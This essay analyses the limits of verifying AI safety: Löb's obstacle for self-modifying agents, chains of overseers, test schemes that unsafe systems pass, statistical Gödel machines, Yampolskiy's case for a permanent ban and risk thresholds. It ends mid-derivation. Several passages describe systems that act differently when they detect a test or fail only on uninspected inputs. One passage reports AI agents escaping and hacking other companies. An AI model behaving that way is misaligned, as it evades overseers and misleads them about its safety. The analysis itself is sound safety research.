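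Ordinary training need not produce programs as extreme as those in Pérez-Acle's proofs, which contain the checker, run it in full and still have time to contradict it. Developers can block this construction by giving the checker more computing time than the system has. A system may still cause the checker to fail without containing a copy of it, by behaving differently when it detects signs of a test. Optimisation can also help developers, who can train systems to fit a form that a checker recognises as safe. The checker's error rate on a trained system therefore depends on how developers produced the system and whether the checker's verdicts influenced the training. Computability theory doesn't determine whether that rate is high or low.

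## Self-modification, self-trust and the chain of overseers

An assessment of a program covers only the version that was checked. If an AI system can rewrite its own code or design its replacement, the version in use next month may be one that nobody has examined. An assessor then also needs grounds to believe that later versions will also be safe.

One plan is to let the system change itself only after proving that the change is acceptable. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design, rewrites its code only when it finds a proof that the rewrite will improve its expected results. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that such a check never accepts a bad change if its proof system is sound, but that it misses infinitely many good ones. A cautious designer might accept that limitation. A more serious problem arises when the replacement will also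 rely on its own proofs.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel showed in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*).

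Löb's theorem limits when a formal system can prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. For any statement S, a system T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it can also prove S.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", and add to T the axiom that S is false. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove S. But if T doesn't prove S, adding the axiom causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. "S is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves S. A system that proved this conditional for every statement S would prove every statement, including that 1 equals 2.

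### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program controls a chemical plant and may take an action only after proving in a formal theory T that the action is safe. It considers handing control to a faster program that follows the same rule. The old program can't work out every future action of the new one, so it has to argue generally that those actions will be safe because the new program will act only when T proves an action safe. This assumes that whatever T proves about safety is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this assumption for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe. The old program therefore can't approve the new one, even though both follow the same rule.

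Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of agents much like themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker formal system, because a strong system can prove some weaker ones sound, but if this is repeated, each generation is weaker than the last.

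Researchers have found partial ways round the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can prove that it may activate the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. It also suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one logical model, naive approaches either run into the obstacle or create a new problem by letting an agent put off an important task for ever.

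Another approach is to change the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to self-referential sentences combined with three common assumptions: that an agent believes whatever its logic proves, that it believes the direct consequences of its beliefs, and that whenever it believes something, it believes that it does. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when self-referential sentences are allowed, and the paper offers two replacements that avoid this.

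The obstacle limits what a system can prove about itself or equally strong systems. It does not make the successor dangerous or prevent engineers from examining it with a stronger formal system. If the plant's program follows its rule strictly, it does not hand over to the successor.

Removing the obstacle would also not make an agent's proofs about its environment certain. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that these proofs rest on assumed probabilities, for instance about the agent's observations and the reliability of its memory. If so, they are no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions.

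### Trusting one's own future beliefs

Löb's theorem is about proof and does not carry over directly to an agent that assigns probabilities. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, announced an early result for the probabilistic case. Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. The draft shows that such a language can still contain its own probability function and make nearly exact statements about it, but it does not show how to compute that function.

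*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day while a slow process of deduction proves theorems. The paper treats each statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, with the probability as its price. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit from its prices while risking only limited losses. The algorithm meets this standard by simulating an economy of such traders and setting each day's prices so that none of them can make unlimited profit.

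The self-trust property compares today's probabilities with those of a later day. For a number *p* and a statement φ (more exactly, for any efficiently computable sequence of statements, one per day), it is

E_now[ 1(φ) × Ind(P_later(φ) > *p*) ] ≳ *p* × E_now[ Ind(P_later(φ) > *p*) ].

E_now is the expected value by today's probabilities, and 1(φ) equals 1 if φ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is a gradual switch that goes from 0 to 1 as the later probability rises past *p*. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero over the days". Dividing both sides by the expected value of the switch shows roughly that, with *p* = 95%, the reasoner now considers φ at least 95% likely on the supposition that it will later consider φ more than 95% likely.

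The switch is gradual because some sentences refer to their own probability, such as one that is true exactly when its probability on a certain day is below 80%. Confidence in this sentence would make it false, and doubt would make it true. A logical inductor gives such sentences probabilities that approach 80% so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side the price will fall on. With a sharp switch, the theorem would require the reasoner to trust its later confidence in the sentence, even though it knows that this confidence would make the sentence false.

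Gödel's theorem still holds, but it is a much smaller obstacle here. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor based on ordinary arithmetic becomes almost certain that no contradiction can be proved within a given length, even if that length grows extremely fast from day to day. But the probability it assigns to arithmetic being consistent for proofs of any length never approaches 100%.

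None of this bounds the risk from a real AI system. The error in the self-trust property vanishes only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues report poor bounds on how fast, so the result can't be used to determine the error on a particular day. They describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently and makes no decisions. The property also connects a reasoner's beliefs with its own later beliefs, not with those of a newly designed successor, and a reasoner with harmful aims could satisfy it fully.

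*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses decisions, which the earlier work left out. It studies agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation, and proves that such agents have no positive preference for modifying themselves. The result assumes that an agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour and not on how it reasons. For agents that choose one action at a time, it also assumes that their separate choices coordinate well, which the paper calls "bold and unjustifiable". Even if the result did not need that assumption, an agent that preserves its properties would also preserve any bad ones.

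### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that probability and testing offer no escape either. The argument starts from a rule of modification, a computable procedure that turns each version of a system into the next. The theorem is that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change leaves its safety status the same. The proof has four steps:

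1. The next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour, and not on how the code is written.
2. A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and so does its next version. Its status stays the same.
3. At least one safe program has an unsafe next version. Its status changes.
4. "The change leaves its status the same" is therefore a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no procedure decides it for every program.

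The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion from it: even if an algorithm is told that the current version is safe, it can't decide whether the next one will be. This doesn't always follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and each modification removes the answers to all inputs except one. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm can decide correctly by always answering "unsafe". No algorithm can decide whether the current version in the example is safe, but the stronger conclusion assumes that this is already known.

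The conclusion does hold for other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers a particular request with "no", and its next version will answer that request the way the current version answers a different one. Knowing that the current version is safe doesn't help determine whether the next version will be, because no algorithm can determine how every program answers the other request.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. This is too strong, because a proof may exist for a particular system even when no algorithm works for all systems. Developers can also choose how a system may modify itself. For example, a delivery robot could keep learning new routes indefinitely while a fixed filter blocks any command above a set speed, and a proof about the filter would cover every later version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts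 that restricting the permitted changes can take a system outside the theorem's scope, though this limits its ability to improve.

Developers can also check every new version after the change. Gumbau Mezquita points out that this takes time, and that a system that starts acting before the check is complete acts without certification. Making the system wait prevents this, but the check could still be wrong.

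### A tower of overseers

Developers might have a second AI system supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that each added overseer raises the same problem, so the last one in any finite chain remains uncertified. An overseer much weaker than the system below it can examine only part of that system's behaviour, so a harmful change could lie entirely in the part it doesn't examine. An overseer that can represent everything the system might do must itself be able to run any program. If it also modifies itself under a rule like the one above, no algorithm can decide in general whether it will remain a good overseer. Gumbau Mezquita applies this argument to debate and similar proposals for supervising strong systems with weaker judges.

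The argument assumes that the overseers modify themselves, but supervision doesn't require this. Engineers could freeze an overseer and study that version for as long as they like. The theorem rules out a general procedure for certifying overseers, but not a proof about a particular one. Results of this kind also don't cover human judgement. Moser and colleagues prove that no automated gate can accept all improvements and nothing else, but note that their theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a human.

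In engineering, too, the final overseer is normally uncertified. The inspectors who approve a reactor are fallible, and no infallible body checks them. A risk bound depends on how often each overseer misses a harmful change and whether they miss the same ones. If three overseers each miss one harmful change in ten and their errors are independent, all three miss about one in a thousand. If they share a blind spot, all three may miss one in ten, and adding more overseers who share it does not help. The regress alone does not determine which case is closer to reality.

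### Passing every test while unsafe

Gumbau Mezquita's evasion theorem is the part of the argument meant to cover statistical evidence. It applies to any test scheme that checks a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage and certifies the system whenever all the behaviour checked is correct. For every such scheme, there is a sequence of unsafe systems, each a modified successor of the one before, that the scheme certifies at every stage.

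At each stage, the construction produces a system that behaves correctly on the inputs the scheme will inspect and incorrectly on all others. The scheme detects only correct behaviour and certifies the system. Some violation always goes undetected, because the scheme inspects only finitely many of the infinitely many inputs. In a simple version, the scheme tests inputs 0 to 10 at stage 10, and the system fails from input 11 onwards. At stage 11 the scheme also tests input 11, but by then the system handles that input correctly and fails from 12 onwards.

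From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that developers who certify each version at 99.9% confidence, allow one change and then test again have replaced an impossibility with a risk of undetected failure. The construction shows that perfect test results are compatible with failure elsewhere, so such tests alone cannot provide a guarantee. But it contains no probabilities, and the paper says that the sequence need not be likely to arise by accident.

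The same construction could be used to argue against trusting a bridge. For any finite list of test loads, one can describe a bridge that carries every load on the list and collapses under all others. Engineers don't lose confidence over this, because the physics of steel lets them infer from the loads they tested how a bridge will behave under those they didn't, so one that carries forty tonnes will almost certainly carry thirty-nine.

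When a checker passes a system, whether AI or anything else, the remaining risk depends on what share of unsafe systems would also pass. The evasion theorem shows only that some unsafe system passes, which is true whether one in a million of them would pass or all of them would. If all of them would, a pass is no evidence of safety.

### What would turn it into a limit on confidence

If real unsafe systems tend to fail exactly where nobody looks, most of them would pass tests much as safe ones do, and even a long clean record would be weak evidence of safety. That premise is a claim about how developers produce systems and how those systems behave under test. It may hold for only some training methods, so it needs evidence in each case.

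The theorem's proof also assumes that the test inputs are known in advance. It treats them as a fixed, computable list and builds the system around that list. In practice, developers might train a system on the test questions, or a capable system might predict them. Something would also have to exploit this knowledge, such as training that rewards passing the test regardless of behaviour elsewhere. Under both conditions, a system like the one in the proof could actually arise, and passing the known test would be little evidence of how it behaves on other inputs.

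Assessors can undermine this premise by drawing inputs at random after the developer has frozen the system. If a system has a million possible inputs and behaves correctly only on a known list of a thousand, a single random input has a 99.9% chance of exposing it. A system that fails on very few inputs is much harder to catch, but random sampling lets assessors calculate its chance of passing.

Keeping the test secret helps for similar reasons, but it becomes less effective over time because every verdict that developers or the system see, and every leaked transcript, makes the gate easier to predict. Moser and colleagues say that secrecy defends against a particular attacker but does not repair the guarantee, since the system that would defeat the gate exists whether or not anyone can find it.

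### Risk over a long series of changes

Even a small risk per change adds up. If each change independently has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an undetected fault, the chance of at least one fault in a thousand changes is about 63%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires the per-change risks to have a finite sum even over endless changes. It also requires the gate's chances of accepting a good change to add up to infinity, which rules out a gate that meets the first condition by rejecting everything. A finite sum is necessary but not sufficient, because a total risk of 90% is also finite and a decision needs a small total.

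Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, show how to keep the total probability of one kind of error small. They replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test of whether a candidate scores better on average than the current version. The developer sets the acceptable probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement, say 5%, and divides it among the tests. For example, the developer can allow the *k*-th test an error probability of 5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)), which gives 2.5%, then 0.83%, then 0.42%, and adds up to 5% over infinitely many tests. The guarantee needs valid evidence for each test, and fresh random samples drawn after the candidate is frozen are enough.

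The number of comparisons needed rises slowly as the error allowance shrinks. By a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 240,000 paired comparisons are enough to give a change that raises the average score by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, a 90% chance of acceptance on the first test, and about 500,000 are enough on the hundredth. Without this kind of control, errors accumulate quickly. In one simulation of 2,000 runs with up to 40 changes each, a policy of adopting any change that looked better in eight comparisons accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of runs.

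This shows that confidence can survive endless self-modification, but only confidence in an average score, not in safety. A change could raise the average and add a rare catastrophe. The score may also leave out something that matters, and Moser and colleagues show how such a gap can widen with every accepted change. For example, a system might solve all ten tasks on a benchmark correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes the system fast enough on one more task but makes it fail another. After five updates, the benchmark score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the system can solve at any speed has fallen from ten to five. Every update passed a gate that measured the benchmark score without error. An occasional test with a longer time limit would have revealed the loss.

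Wu and colleagues also require a protected layer that the system can't bypass or rewrite. This layer contains the evaluator, the access to test data, the test itself and the record of the remaining error allowance. To change it, developers need a separate argument that the new layer is valid, because a certificate issued under the old rules does not cover it.

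## The step from "not certain" to "not safe enough"

None of the theorems about checkers and overseers fixes how much safety is enough. A regulator could accept them all and still license an advanced AI system, just as regulators license airliners that nobody has proved safe. To turn a lack of certainty into a reason against building the system, someone has to add a premise about the level of safety that the decision requires. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, states that premise openly. His argument runs as follows:

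1. Nobody can show that a superintelligence would always remain safe.
2. Where a failure could mean human extinction, anything less than complete safety is insufficient.
3. So nobody should build a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that people may end up with "a probabilistically safe system", but holds that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". In September, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. It would be a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake, no matter how capable it became, how often it improved itself or who attacked it.

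In 2022 he wanted people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans, and he wrote that people could make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which was much better than doing nothing. He now says that a pause is not enough and that "it has to be a permanent ban". His earlier advice treats partial safety as worthwhile, which is hard to reconcile with his demand for complete safety. If only complete safety counted, cutting the risk of extinction from 50% to 1% would be worthless.

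Yampolskiy also makes a stronger claim, that no possible design for a superintelligence is controllable. When the podcast's host asked about his estimate that the chance of extinction is above 99%, he answered that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and that the individual nines don't correspond to any property of a model. He thinks that once an uncontrolled system exists, it will eventually do something with us.

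If AI is almost certain to cause human extinction, there is no need to demand complete safety, because any sensible limit on risk would rule out a danger that large. But that claim needs evidence about what AI systems will do. Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* analyses an argument of this type, whose premises are forecasts that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Most of the impossibility results that Yampolskiy collects are about proof, prediction and verification. They don't establish these forecasts, because a system may be safe even if nobody can prove it.

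He does offer one argument that the first general AI is likely to be unsafe. Most AI projects devote no resources to avoiding side effects, so he treats the first general AI as a random draw from the designs that are easiest to build, of which only a tiny minority are safe. But developers train, test and reject systems, so the draw isn't random, and counting possible designs can't show how much this selection changes the odds.

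Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on anyone who says that control is possible. Safety cases are based on the same rule. This rule is a good reason to withhold permission until there is sufficient evidence, but a permanent ban requires the further claim that there will never be sufficient evidence.

### No second chance

Yampolskiy demands complete safety partly because nobody recovers from extinction. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he contrasts this with ordinary computer security, where the victim of a hack gets a new password and a new credit card. He says that controlling a superintelligence means creating "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more.

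Safety requires that no software fault lead to extinction before something else can stop it. This is a weaker requirement than zero bugs, because most faults never cause a disaster. Still, AI developers can't rely on aviation's method of starting with a small fleet and learning from the first failure, because that works only if humanity survives the failure. Yampolskiy adds that a sufficiently capable system could escape during testing, before anyone had decided whether to deploy it.

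Informed people make different forecasts about whether early failures will be survivable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break the arguments of guests on Fridman's podcast into separate premises. It compares Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people can manage catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

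Recent escapes partly support both sides. According to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. People survived these failures and could learn from them, as LeCun would expect. But Yampolskiy stresses that the agents went undetected for months, and a more capable system might do irreversible damage in less time.

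If there is no second chance, the acceptable risk should be very low, though not necessarily zero, and assessors need strong evidence before the first attempt. Physicists have faced the same kind of decision about experiments that could conceivably cause a catastrophe.

We can't choose between options by treating extinction as so bad that any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit, because every option carries some chance of extinction. A world without superintelligence could still end in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so this rule would count worlds with and without superintelligence as infinitely bad.

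Yampolskiy's more practical answer is that narrow systems, such as one that only predicts how proteins fold, would supply the economic and scientific benefits without the danger. If he is right, banning superintelligence would be the better choice even if its risk were small, and nobody would need to insist on complete safety. The argument would then depend on how much narrow tools can do and on whether a ban would hold.

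### How risk accumulates

His other reason is time. A superintelligence would have to stay safe indefinitely, and a small yearly risk adds up just as a small risk per self-modification does. Let *r*ₜ be the probability of extinction in year *t*, given survival until then. The probability of surviving *n* years is

(1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ).

At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% per year, the probability of extinction is about 63% within 1,000 years and approaches 100% over longer periods.

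The result is very different if the risk falls. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and halves each year. The yearly risks are then 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.025% and so on. Their sum never exceeds 0.2%, so the total probability of extinction never exceeds 0.2% either, however long the future lasts.

| Yearly risk | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
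| Constant at one in ten million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |
| 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 0.52% | 0.75% | 100% |
| 0.1%, halving each year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Extinction is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to infinity (or one of them is 100%). The accumulation argument therefore needs the premise that the risk does not fall, or falls too slowly to keep the sum finite. The simplest such premise is that nobody can ever push the yearly risk below some floor above zero.

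Even then, extinction may take a very long time to become likely. In the third row of the table, the annual risk falls to half its starting level in the second year and a third in the third year. Extinction is eventually certain, but the cumulative risk is still only about 2.4% after 13.8 billion years, the present age of the universe. A floor of one in ten million per year gives a cumulative risk of 0.01% over a thousand years. Anyone who argues that a particular system is unsafe because risk accumulates has to say how high the floor is and which period matters.

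Without those figures, the argument applies to far more than AI. Any constant yearly risk of nuclear war or a large asteroid impact also makes disaster certain over unlimited time. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also be certain to fail eventually if it had any constant yearly chance of failing. If the chance that somebody breaks the ban is 0.1% per year, it has about a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 years. Yampolskiy says that not building something is easy because nobody has to do anything. That is true for one laboratory, but a permanent ban requires people to keep every laboratory and government from building superintelligence, and they could fail in any year.

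Risk also adds up across systems. *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (The Strategist, 2025) reports that Yampolskiy compared control to a device that guarantees "every model, ever made by every company". A thousand independent systems that each carry a 0.1% annual risk are as dangerous in one year as one such system is over a thousand years. This is a good reason to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each product.

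Risks that come from the same hidden flaw add up differently from independent risks. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw, that a flawed system causes extinction within ten years, and that a sound one never does. The total risk is terrible, but it never rises above 10%, and if humanity survived the ten years, people would know that the system was sound. Similarly, in Rushby's model of airliners, the chance of a failure-free record never drops below the probability that the design has no critical fault.

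That ceiling exists only while the system and its circumstances stay the same. Yampolskiy argues that they won't, because AI systems will keep learning, changing themselves and facing new attackers. The yearly risk could then rise as well as fall.

### Arguments that the risk cannot fall

Yampolskiy quotes an old statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, about what a proof of impossibility would have to show. One such proof would show that an AI can't keep its goals knowably stable through many rounds of self-modification with "bounded low cumulative failure probability". It would have to establish that every possible design either resembles the first three rows of the table or has a total too high to accept.

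*Designing for perpetual control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "perpetual learning machine" that keeps modifying itself in response to the world. The essay supposes that only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of changes are safe. It suggests that, given enough time (in practice, hundreds of years), the machine will leave the safe sequences.

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen propose that selection would make machinery unsafe for people if it could operate, repair and reproduce itself without them. Some variants of its parts and code would happen to have side effects that helped them last longer or spread, and these would become more common even if no system intended it. Hardware tolerates temperatures and pressures that would kill people, so the planet would gradually change to suit the machinery. Controls that protect people would hold back its growth, so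 selection would remove those controls. Landry estimates that this process would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

They expect correction to fail because monitoring can't keep up. Tracking the effects of one component takes many others, each with effects of its own. They conclude that extinction becomes certain over time, and that nobody can ever establish a sound statistical guarantee that the long-run risk will stay below any reasonable percentage. The second conclusion is already about confidence rather than certainty, so if it is true, replacing "proved safe" with "shown to have a low risk" does not answer it.

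The mechanism is plausible, since selection needs only variation, copying and differences in survival. The claim that correction must fail is less convincing. A machine with few safe paths will eventually leave them if each step carries at least some fixed chance of error, but good correction can make that chance very small. Suppose each stored copy of a crucial instruction has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks. A majority vote among three copies fails about 0.03% of the time, a vote among five fails about 0.001% of the time, and each extra pair of copies cuts the risk by another large factor.

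Proponents reply that error-correcting codes protect stored data by comparing copies, whereas there is no reference copy of the world to check a system's side effects against. That is a fair answer to anyone who relies on those codes alone, but a controller can prevent a particular harm without tracking every effect. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without following the movement of each molecule. The harm that Landry and Ellen describe is a change in the conditions people need to live, which would be large and measurable well before it became fatal. It is harder to know whether anyone would still have the power to reverse it in an economy that no longer needed people. Their argument is a reason to keep that power, but it doesn't establish a minimum risk for every system people could build.

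Two papers claim mathematical support for a similar pessimism. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) concerns systems flexible enough to imitate any function. It argues that catastrophic failures are dense among the possible behaviours of such a system, and that the system's attempts to make itself safer create new failure modes faster than they remove old ones. Neither claim is enough to establish how large the risk is. A dense set can have probability zero. For example, there is a fraction between any two numbers, but a number drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction. The number of failure modes doesn't determine the risk either, because some occur far more often than others. If a repair removes a fault that occurs once in a hundred uses and adds ten that each occur once in a million, there are more faults, but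 the risk falls from 1% to about 0.001%.

The other paper, *The Alignment Trap* (2025), argues that optimising for capability works against safety. It also calls a "safety-critical AI system" logically impossible, on the grounds that safety engineering relies on listing every failure mode and nobody can do this for AI. Engineers don't meet that standard for reactors either, since they can analyse only the accident sequences they identify. The paper itself lists accepting irreducible risk among the options, alongside limiting capability and looking for new approaches to safety.

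None of these arguments shows that the yearly risk must stay above a floor. Equally, nobody has shown that it will fall.

### Rare failures at scale

Large numbers can make a tiny failure rate dangerous within days. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, published in November, gives three reasons why near-perfect alignment may not be good enough:

- **Repeated exposure:** millions of uses can turn a very small failure rate into many failures.
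- **Amplification:** a system that copies itself can spread one failure to many others.
- **Change over time:** competition may favour systems that perform or persist better at the expense of alignment.

Suppose people use a system a billion times a day and want the yearly probability of a catastrophe to stay below one in a thousand. If every use carries the same independent risk, that risk must be below about three in a quadrillion. This is far stricter than aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, and no feasible number of test runs could directly confirm that the system meets it.

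The estimated risk depends heavily on the assumption that each use is independent. Copies of one model share their faults, so the risk may depend mainly on whether a dangerous fault exists. In that case, a billion uses carry much less risk than a billion independent chances of failure would. But shared faults also mean that many copies can fail at once, and Großmann's point about amplification is that one failure can cause others. Most failures do limited damage. For example, a chatbot could give a million people slightly wrong recipes without making a catastrophe more likely.

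Großmann considers the objection that approximate alignment is enough. He agrees that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but answers that rare failures can accumulate, spread and grow under competitive pressure. He concludes that people cannot assume that making individual failures rare solves the problem. This conclusion is well supported and fairly modest. It shows that a limit on failures has to cover the whole deployment, including copying and later changes, but leaves open whether such a limit is achievable.

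Großmann's practical conclusion is also very different from Yampolskiy's. He criticises the idea that AI development should stop until someone has solved alignment, because he thinks a once-and-for-all solution may never come. He recommends continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society, clear responsibility for those who deploy agents, and institutions that can absorb failures. That programme has little to offer for systems whose first serious failure would be fatal, since monitoring and repair need time.

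Haider's position in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* is even closer to Yampolskiy's at the start. Haider cites Yampolskiy's work and many of the same theorems to argue that complete control of a superintelligence is impossible, but recommends accepting "a small but non-zero error rate" and spending resources on detecting and limiting deviations. The two therefore agree that certainty is impossible but disagree about what level of safety is enough. Haider doesn't say how small the error rate should be or how to measure it.

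### Expecting catastrophe without demanding certainty

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky explains why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, but he does not ask for provable alignment or absolute certainty that an AI won't do so. He would accept a powerful system that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He argues that people are not on course to solve alignment in practice, in time, at the first critical attempt, though he does not claim that it is impossible in principle.

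Yudkowsky's 50% is a standard for a pivotal task, not for commercial products. By a pivotal task, he means one that would stop others from building a system that kills everyone. He expects everyone to die without such a task, so even a large risk of a billion deaths looks to him like an improvement. His position shows that the acceptable level of risk depends on the alternatives, and that someone can oppose current AI development without requiring complete safety.

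The difference also affects what would end a ban. Yudkowsky's institute, in a statement that Großmann quotes, wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Yampolskiy wants it never to resume, because he thinks the problem will never be solved.

### Limits in numbers

If the limit is not zero, someone has to propose another figure. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective under which a probability of one in ten million per year is unacceptable for an event that kills at least a thousand people. At a constant rate just below that limit, the chance of such an event over a thousand years is about 0.01%, so the accumulation of risk over that period is not enough reason alone to reject the limit.

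Extinction presumably calls for a lower limit. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, one in ten million per year for a thousand deaths becomes about one in eighty trillion for eight billion. Engineers now have no evidence that could show a new technology meets that limit, so it would have almost the same effect as Yampolskiy's demand for complete safety, but it doesn't require the premise that only zero risk is acceptable.

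Whether to scale the limit this way is a value judgement. Some people would set a stricter limit, because extinction also prevents all later generations. Others would point out that a limit so far below the yearly risk of nuclear war hardly changes humanity's chances of survival, and that the effort of meeting it might save more lives elsewhere. Even someone who tolerates a risk of one in a million per year needs evidence that the risk is that low.

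Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), distinguish a risk threshold, which states how likely a given harm is allowed to be, from a capability threshold, which states what a system must not be able to do without further safeguards. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advise companies to choose acceptable risks first, use them to set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those capability thresholds. A company can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen much more easily than it can estimate the yearly probability of a pandemic.

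### California's SB 1047

Lawmakers in California tried to express the required level of safety in words. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate the largest AI models. The first version exempted developers from many of its duties if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone create a weapon that causes mass casualties. Developers had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

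Critics objected that nobody could rule out such harm. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that the builder of a general-purpose model can't practically ensure that nobody will use it to cause damage on the scale the bill described. He compared this to a maker of electric motors, who can't ensure that no motor ends up in a bomb. The problem is worst for models with published weights, because anyone can retrain them.

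Later amendments required "reasonable assurance" instead, and one specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. In August 2024, after further criticism from AI companies, Wiener replaced reasonable assurance with "reasonable care" and removed the threat of perjury charges. The legislature passed this version, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

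The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care was larger than it sounds, because it moved the standard from the system to the developer's conduct. A developer who offers reasonable assurance needs grounds for believing that the model's risk is acceptable. Under reasonable care, a company could do everything a careful company would and still have no idea whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

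Ng's objection is strong against a duty to exclude all harm, but weaker against a duty to provide reasonable assurance. American nuclear licensing also uses the phrase "reasonable assurance", and it doesn't demand zero risk. But nuclear engineers could estimate the danger from the failure rates of components, while AI developers in 2024 had no accepted way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet.

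## How much confidence testing can give

The most direct way to estimate a system's failure rate is to run it many times and count the failures. This requires no theory of how the system works, which makes it attractive for language models, whose inner workings nobody designed piece by piece. Software engineers studied the limits of this method in the early 1990s, as computers took over safety-critical tasks in aircraft and reactors.

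Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence anyone can have in complex software before it enters service. They considered some extreme requirements, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for aircraft systems and fewer than one in a trillion hours for a processor controlling urban trains. The aviation figure is not unreasonable, because even if a system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

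### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, and an assessor wants to know the chance that it will run for another *t*. Littlewood and Strigini assume a constant average failure rate λ, so the program survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*). The assessor starts with no opinion about λ, which they represent by giving every possible rate the same weight. The answer follows in three steps:

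1. A program with failure rate λ had a probability of e^(−λ*t*₀) of producing the clean record.
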